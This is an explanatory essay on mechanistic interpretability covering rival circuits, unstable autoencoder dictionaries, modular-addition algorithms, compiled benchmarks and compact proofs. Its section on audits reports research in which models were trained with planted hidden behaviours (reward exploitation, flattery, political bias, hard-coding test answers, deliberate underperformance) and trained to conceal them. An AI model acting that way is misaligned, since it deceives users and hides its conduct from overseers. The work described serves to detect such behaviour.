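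The smallest circuit can also be wrong about the network. If h1 and h2 were the whole mechanism, changing h3 would have no effect. But if we set h3 to 2 while both switches are off, the lamp lights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two internal nodes copy the input and either is enough to produce the output. If we allow only minimal circuits, the two nodes are tied. Intervening on one node at a time is a stricter test, and only the largest circuit, which contains both nodes, predicts every result.

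### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can search for a second circuit that does the same task, although nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for connections in GPT-2 that could complete the sentences about Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both completed every sentence correctly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections.

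After 20 searches, only 11 connections belonged to every circuit. Without the penalty, the number rose only to 20. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time on its own. Deleting any one of the three from the complete model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which they take as evidence that no part is indispensable. But deleting any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%, so the three matter a good deal together.

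The choice of output measure again affects how many rival interpretations fit. These circuits were tested only on whether they ranked the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare this requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4% with the looser requirement and 34% with the stricter one.

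Circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. In this task, the model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". The circuits for rare and common tokens looked specialised, but each worked about as well on the others' tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of the performance. The tests can detect a difference when there is one, since they found one in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

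The result may not hold for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits and reported that its alternative circuits can't replace one another. What researchers find also depends on the size of a circuit's parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole layers and attention heads stay much the same from one input to another but also look alike for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but change with the input.

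### How many neurons it takes to turn Scar into Simba

Cammarata's essay on clean neurons includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons to find out how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

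The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") into the run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate answer, in this case Simba.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that flip "Scar" | Flipped questions where two separate subsets each suffice |
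|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. Separate subsets of neurons that could each flip the answer were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a small margin between the two answers and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the data.

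Simple arithmetic could explain this pattern without two competing mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be split into three separate groups of four. If the margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, so many of these separate subsets probably contribute to one combined effect. This applies only to the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected beforehand, and other neurons may have the same effect.

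Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why it isn't enough for selected neurons to have a larger effect than random ones. Qwen3-0.6B chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and new countries. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and nothing suggested that the signal was about Paris or any other capital.

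### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem one step earlier, because training the same autoencoder twice can give two different sets of parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

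By this standard, two dictionaries for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for detection. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

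Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should measure and improve agreement between runs, because otherwise they can't build on one another's results. They report a consistency of 0.80 with a suitable design, but this is an average similarity between matched latents, so we can't compare it directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%.

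Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their dictionaries agree more, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already nearly as good as the reference. They also prove that the dictionaries will eventually agree under four conditions. One is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, which extra data can't ensure.

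The disagreement between dictionaries may matter less than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Deleting latents that almost never reappeared affected the model's predictions much less than deleting latents that almost always did, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of the unstable ones.

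The unstable latents also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. The dictionaries seem to use different axes for this region, and to that extent the rival interpretations are different coordinates for the same thing. But the region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding the same region in every run is a much weaker form of agreement than finding the same features.

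### The clock and the pizza

The transformer that added numbers on a circle used the Clock algorithm, which adds two angles by multiplying cosines and sines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) made one change to a transformer's attention, giving every position the same fixed weight, and found that the model used a different algorithm, which they call Pizza. On an ordinary clock, Pizza adds 5 hours to 9 o'clock as follows.

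1. Place both numbers on the circle. As before, the 9 is at (0, −1) and the 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5).
2. Take the point halfway between them, (−0.43, −0.25). It lies inside the circle at 210 degrees, halfway between the two angles.
3. Double this angle. The result is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2 o'clock. Their midpoint is at 30 degrees, opposite the other midpoint, and doubling 30 degrees gives 60 again. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

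The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c when adding a and b. On a circle where each step turns by the angle w, they are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, the midpoint is at the centre, so every answer scores zero. Pizza networks need several circles to cover these cases. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and three circles gave 91.4%.

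This difference lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. Pizza explained 99% of the variation and Clock explained 75%. A researcher who had considered only Clock might have accepted 75% as a good fit for a noisy network.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a failure of identifiability, since the evidence favours one algorithm in each network. It is like the two XOR networks, where knowing the task doesn't reveal the method. (Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of Pizza at once.)

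McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on the circle, and the right answer is the number in all the sets.

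This account also covers deeper networks. It assumes that each neuron responds to a single frequency, and it predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched the paper's experiments. Clock and Pizza agree on what the circles do together, but they still conflict about how a network combines two numbers on one circle. Only Pizza predicts that the network will have trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

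### Remedies

If different runs produce different axes for the same region, one remedy is to interpret the region as a whole. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study blocks, groups of coordinates that together represent one concept. For some kinds of model, earlier theorems guarantee that training will find the right blocks but do not determine the coordinates inside each block. Zaghw and colleagues ask whether setting a concept to some value still means the same thing when those coordinates change.

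According to the theorem, a reversible change preserves every possible interpretation if it only rewrites coordinates within blocks and then rearranges the blocks, and if researchers track where each block went. Any other reversible change will spoil at least one possible interpretation, though it may leave others intact.

The paper's example uses XOR. Suppose one representation stores x1 and x2 in separate coordinates, and another stores "x1 and x2 differ" and x2. Both contain the same information. In the first, turning x1 off means setting its coordinate to 0. In the second, it means setting the first coordinate to the value of x2, because when x1 is off, x1 and x2 differ exactly when x2 is on. That value changes with x2, so x1 no longer corresponds cleanly to one coordinate.

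The theorem gives researchers a good reason to intervene on complete blocks, but it assumes that they have the right blocks. Zaghw and colleagues cite guarantees for special architectures, and their experiment used small autoencoders on artificial data. No comparable result guarantees that an ordinary sparse autoencoder's latents fall into the right blocks. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is far too large to stand for one concept.

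Another remedy is to compare models without first choosing an interpretation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two models interpretively equivalent if they share an interpretation, whatever it is. They base their test on the idea that changing parts a model doesn't need for a task leaves its interpretation the same.

1. Make a variant of model 1 by changing parts outside its circuit for the task.
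2. Check whether model 1's activations are more similar to the variant's or to model 2's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's.
3. Do the same starting from model 2, and repeat with many variants.
4. If each model is closer to its own variants only about half the time, the score is near 1. If it always is, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers written by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six methods, four that sorted the list and two that counted to find duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same method scored high, pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting model with a counting model averaged 0.01. On the sentences about Mary and John, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13,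 while pairs within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

The test can save work, because an interpretation of a small model could carry over to a large one that passes. But using it requires a circuit to determine which parts are safe to change, and Chen and colleagues found many circuits for this task in GPT-2. The test also can't be used to choose between rival interpretations, because if two models are equivalent and one has three interpretations that fit equally well, the other presumably has the same three.

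### Whether there has to be a single answer

Pragmatists in the philosophy of science, such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, judge an explanation by how well it serves the person who asked for it. On this view, rival circuits are harmless if each lets researchers predict and control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that pragmatism can resolve the argument over the "interpretability illusion", because Wu and colleagues wanted a method that predicts and controls behaviour, while Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which pathway the model normally uses.

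An explanation that is good enough for one purpose may fail when the purpose changes. In the network with the copied neuron, "h1 and h2" is enough to predict whether the lamp lights. But someone who deletes h1 to keep the lamp off will find that it still lights, because h3 does the same job. Only an explanation that includes all three neurons serves both purposes.

Pluralists expect several explanations to coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. This view fits modular addition, where McCracken and colleagues' account and the Pizza algorithm can both be true of one network. But pluralism doesn't justify accepting rival explanations that answer the same question at the same level of detail and contradict each other.

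Others think there must be one true mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "ur-explanation" is unique by definition. Chen and colleagues say that most research on circuits rests on a similar unstated assumption, and they regard their overlapping and non-overlapping circuits as evidence against it. A defender could reply that the complete network has only one causal structure and that each small circuit leaves part of it out. This is true of the copied-neuron network, whose full equation is not in dispute. But then only the full record of the arithmetic is guaranteed to be unique, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves think such a record is seldom a good explanation.

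Researchers can also rank rival interpretations by their virtues, the best known of which are simplicity and unification. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued in the 1970s and 1980s that explaining means covering many facts with few assumptions or patterns of argument. McCracken and colleagues' account does well by this standard because it covers Clock, Pizza and deeper networks together. It achieves this by leaving out the trouble with opposite pairs, so anyone who ranks explanations this way also has to decide how much detail to give up.

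How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it. "The number of inputs that are on" is one variable in arithmetic, but it has three possible values, so a language of two-valued gates needs two variables to represent it. Two researchers using different notations could therefore disagree about which of two correct explanations is simpler. Simplicity is still a reasonable guide when the simpler explanation also makes better predictions on new inputs, which researchers can check.

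Classical mechanics gives some support to the view that rival interpretations are acceptable. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

### Quine's rival translation manuals

The philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known argument that interpretations can conflict even when nothing determines which is correct. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit too, since a rabbit is never present without its undetached parts.

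Asking more questions doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate the questions too. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but if the phrase translated as "the same as" really means "part of the same animal as", the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree about individual sentences, and that no fact would make one right and the other wrong.

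Interpretations of networks allow similar adjustments, such as swapping 0 and 1 throughout or using an unrestricted alignment map.

The analogy doesn't extend to the evidence, because Quine's linguist has only what people say and do, whereas a researcher can set h2 to any value and watch y. One deletion is enough to tell the counting network from the comparing one. Most of the rival interpretations in this section fit the results of a particular set of tests, whereas Quine's rival translation manuals would fit the results of every possible test.

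Quine also held that even a complete physical description of the speakers, including their brains, would not settle which translation is right. His claim is about content, so access to every weight doesn't answer it. Interventions can't show whether a direction stands for the Golden Gate Bridge or for text about it, because both labels predict the same result for every intervention.

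## Checking against a known answer, a proof or a practical result

Rival interpretations of a trained network are hard to rule out, partly because researchers usually have no known answer to check them against. They do have one when they build a network around a mechanism they chose, and they can then test whether an interpretability method finds that mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

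*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's parts. Some instructions change the value at each position of a text separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others select pairs of positions and average values over the selected ones, as an attention head does. One example program, which Tracr compiles in six steps, works out what fraction of the letters so far are "x" at each position. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

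1. Draw the program as a graph. A variable called is_x is 1 wherever the letter is "x", and another called frac_prevs averages is_x over the positions so far.
2. List every value that each variable can take.
3. Turn each instruction into a block of weights, either a small group of neurons that works like a lookup table or an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
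5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Unlike an ordinary trained network, this model has source code with named variables, so anyone can check whether a method finds is_x where the compiler put it.

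Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues don't claim that compiled models are realistic. To make them less tidy, the researchers compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a trained matrix and kept all the other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had done.

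### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to contain circuits that Tracr has generated, which gives them more realistic weights than Tracr's own models. The training makes interchange interventions on the part of the network assigned to each program variable, and adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the program's under the same intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the mapping between variables and parts of the network.

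This training doesn't stop other parts of the network from influencing the answer. A stricter version also swaps activity in parts outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. It would penalise h3 in the XOR network with the copied neuron, for example, because changing h3 alone can light the lamp. Only the stricter version produced transformers that correctly implemented the circuits.

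*InterpBench* used the collection's 86 transformers to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did about as well as ACDC.

### Scoring methods on ordinary language models

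Nobody has a list of the right connections for an ordinary language model, so benchmarks have to score something else. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) sets up two competitions that together cover four tasks and five models. In the circuit competition, a method ranks a model's parts or connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and measures how much of the model's performance each one keeps. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the score is the area under the resulting curve.

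We can score the XOR network in a similar way, counting an empty circuit as 0 and the full network as 1. With both hidden neurons deleted, the lamp never lights, which is right in two of the four cases. Restoring h1 alone makes it right in three. If a method ranks h1 first, the curve goes from 0 through 0.5 to 1, and the area under it is 0.5. If it ranks h2 first, the curve is still at 0 after one neuron is restored and reaches 1 only with both, so the area is 0.25. A high score means that a small circuit recovers most of the full network's accuracy, but other circuits may do so too.

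In the other competition, each method locates a proposed variable in the model, and the benchmark changes the activations there and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best and that the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on interventions much like the ones used for scoring, while an autoencoder trains only to reconstruct activations.

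In the 2025 competition, the successful circuit entries combined several methods or filtered out parts whose effects were unstable. The variable entries improved substantially by using non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues showed that non-linear maps can match an algorithm to an untrained model, so a higher score from such a map is progress only if the map fails on a random network.

*InterpBench* presents its own models as a minimum test, because they are very small and each contains only one circuit. If a method can't find the circuit there, it is unlikely to give faithful results on a large language model. Finding the circuit is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large model, which performs many tasks with the same weights. Failure can also be misleading if the built network lacks something the method relies on. For instance, sparse autoencoders look for overlapping features,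 and an uncompressed Tracr model has none. Small changes in how realistic the test is can also change the result a lot, as they did for the TopK autoencoder on artificial data.

### How an interpretation shortens a proof

Researchers can also check an interpretation of a trained network without knowing the answer in advance, by using it to prove something about the network. Suppose we extend the counting network to 20 switches:

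h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x20)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x20 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The lamp now lights only when exactly one switch is on. We could prove this by running the network on all 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 switches. A shorter proof uses the interpretation that both hidden neurons depend only on how many switches are on. We confirm this by checking that the 40 incoming weights all equal 1, and then work out 21 cases, one for each count, for a total of about 60 small steps.

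Training wouldn't make every weight exactly 1. Suppose we know only that each incoming weight is between 0.8 and 1.2. A valid proof has to allow for the worst combination of weights. With one switch on, h1 could be as low as 0.8 and h2 as high as 0.2, so y could be 0.4 and the lamp might stay dark. The proof still works when no switch is on and when four or more are, and these cases make up 99.87% of the switch combinations. But it doesn't cover any of the 20 combinations in which the lamp should light, even though the real network may get all of them right.

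Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers. Each has one attention head and no neurons, and has to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The interpretation is that the head attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copies whatever it attends to.

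The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this interpretation to different degrees. The table gives the averages for five of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one group | 2 million | 70.2% |
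| The same, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with the averaging step and a cheaper estimate of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

Three different numbers are enough because attention takes a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer when the remaining positions all hold 5 and when they all hold 9, it also gives the right answer when they hold a mix of 5s and 9s.

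The averaging step shows how much a bound can depend on how the proof handles the worst case. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts are 10 and 0 for one value of the number and 0 and 10 for another, and the second part can also vary by up to 1 in either direction. The sum is then never below 9. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1. If it first adds the second part's average for each value of the number to the first part, it gets 10 in both cases, and subtracting the largest variation gives 10 − 1 = 9.

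### What a short proof is evidence of

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound have to be judged together. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works, and the bound "the accuracy is at least 0%" has a very short proof that works for every network. A proof that is both short and tight has to use facts about how the network treats whole groups of inputs. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a joint measure of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

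Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require that the program computing the guaranteed lower bound on accuracy never return a value above the network's real accuracy, whatever interpretation it receives. A false interpretation therefore loosens the bound but can't make it false. A wrong written description, by contrast, can still get a good score.

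Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, while the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fit the interpretation better, although in the clearest case the fit explained only about 41% of the variation.

This kind of proof is about roles, so it would be equally valid if the four numbers were ages or prices. It also doesn't rule out a different interpretation with an equally short and tight proof.

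### Where unexplained residue blocks a proof

In an experiment, researchers can delete the parts they can't explain and see whether anything changes. In these transformers, deleting the effect of position on attention left accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. In a proof, researchers have to account for the unexplained parts by assuming that those parts do as much harm as possible, unless they can show otherwise.

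The assumption greatly inflates the estimated error when several matrices act in sequence. The table of attention scores, for example, consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the table separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They had no short explanation of why the real errors mostly don't reinforce one another, and they suspect that often none exists.

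Layers of neurons were a further obstacle, because even the best-understood networks had been explained only up to that point. Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) had checked what the neurons in their addition networks produce by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons in Pizza networks double an angle. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and by a trigonometric identity that area is the score the network needs:

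∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once round the circle, k sets the frequency, and each neuron stands for one value of φ. The identity requires each neuron's output angle to be twice its input angle, which is almost exactly true in the trained weights. Yip and colleagues could then calculate an upper bound on the neurons' error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying every pair of numbers. They also found that the networks use extra circles at double the frequency, which compensate for Pizza's weakness on numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

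### Using proofs to compare rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to judge between two explanations that had both seemed well supported. Their 100 networks learned to combine two reorderings of five items and identify the result, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. In the earlier explanation, each neuron treats certain families of reorderings alike. In the new one, the network has learned a set of vectors, which every reordering only shuffles within the set, and its neurons compare pairs of these vectors.

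Both explanations describe real patterns in the weights. When the researchers turned the earlier one into a proof, it gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof from the new one gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, and took about a third as long as running every input. Many of the networks with a 0% bound turned out to lack something the explanation requires, such as neurons for some of the pairs, so the failed proofs exposed gaps in the researchers' account.

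Interventions had been less decisive. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues took the interventions used to support the earlier explanation and repeated them on a network for which that explanation can't be right, and the results again favoured it. However, a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and a more skilful proof from the same account might have given a higher guarantee.

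### Proofs about larger models

Researchers have to write each of these proofs by hand, for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate them from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of latents. This is difficult because errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, the upper limit on the error rises from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3 and then 4.0 after the fourth.

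Much of the new error comes from latents that act on the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof assumes that only one latent drives each neuron at a time, but in a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest latent supplied only 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made reconstruction about 20% worse. The method currently gives meaningful guarantees for single layers of neurons, but not for a whole model.

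Other researchers prove narrower claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers for circuits whose output stays close to the full network's throughout a small region around each chosen image. Circuits found by testing sample images met this condition in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When a verifier checked every step of the search, all the circuits met it and were only slightly larger, but the average search time for one dataset of photographs rose from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a written program on every input in a stated range, but does not cover whole language models.

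### Audits of models with planted behaviours

For large models, the most demanding external test at present is an audit, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in a 2025 audit found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward. In another audit that year, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

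Human audits are hard to repeat because people can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in total.

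The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning that they used only the model's text. They had the model continue raw text (58.0%), write the user's next message (53.2%) or finish an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%). These tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than chat.

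The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Examples of concealment | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Examples of concealment | about 0 |
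| Invented documents | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can lower an agent's success rate by distracting it. Steering models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the agent followed these leads.

Black-box tools clearly did better in this comparison, but perhaps partly because of the setup. Only they used a helper model, and they did best when the model continued a raw text, where a model trained on invented documents is likely to reproduce them. The researchers think more work on any of the tools could improve the results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from planted behaviours vary with the training method, and that nobody knows whether they carry over to behaviours that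 arise on their own. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret.

### Why a useful label can be wrong

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A successful audit seems to meet this definition, but only if the auditor used knowledge of a mechanism.

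In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's labels referred to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and noticed the bias in its answers. The answers confirmed the bias but not the labels, because a latent that responded to any text about legislation could have had the same label and prompted the same questions.

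An accurate label can also fail to help. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder's labels pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

AuditBench compares the tools with chat alone, so it doesn't show whether the labels help the agent because they are accurate or only because they suggest new topics. Researchers could test this by giving the agent labels from an unrelated model. If it did equally well, the suggestion of new topics would explain the benefit. The same doubt applies to methods that translate activity into text.

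### New inputs, other models and the outside world

A check covers only the inputs it was made on, or the range a proof specifies. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active latents of autoencoders and transcoders before and after replacing one word with a synonym chosen to disrupt them. They measured overlap as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists that share 11 of their 20 latents score 11/29, or 0.38. Averaged over layers, the overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the autoencoder or transcoder. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54.

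In one example, the most active latents changed from a biological sense of "culture" to a workplace one, so someone using them to monitor for dangerous requests would have let this one through. This doesn't prove that the dictionary was wrong, because the model may have processed the two wordings differently. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the underlying model's predicted next word in 21% of cases. Either way, a label checked on one wording may not describe what happens on another.

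Whether an interpretation extends to other models depends on how detailed it is. The account of finding the largest of four numbers held for all 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained, while the account of reorderings held for about half of the 100 networks with the same architecture and task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that a circuit's algorithm often stays much the same across training and model size while the parts that carry it out change. They recommend checking which level of description stays constant and, if necessary, choosing different parts.

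This is one of five principles they draw partly from neuroscience, where researchers have often inferred too much from a single kind of evidence. The others are to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis, and to distinguish information a network holds from information it uses, a part's influence from its role, and the roles of single parts from how they are organised. Zebra finches illustrate the difference between influence and role. Briefly silencing one brain area stops a finch from singing properly, but after permanent damage to it the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other areas too, so it didn't show what the silenced area does.

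Scientists who hope to learn about a subject by training networks on its data have to take a larger step, from explaining the network to explaining the world. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world, because the model may reach its predictions through a different process from the one that produced the data. Confirming the hypothesis requires evidence from outside the model, such as new measurements or experiments.

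The staircase lamp is a simple case. A network trained on records of the switches and the lamp could learn to count the switches that are up, and every test in this section could confirm that it does. But the lamp itself works without counting. In the usual wiring, two wires run between the switches, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire. Someone would have to take the cover off a switch to discover that.
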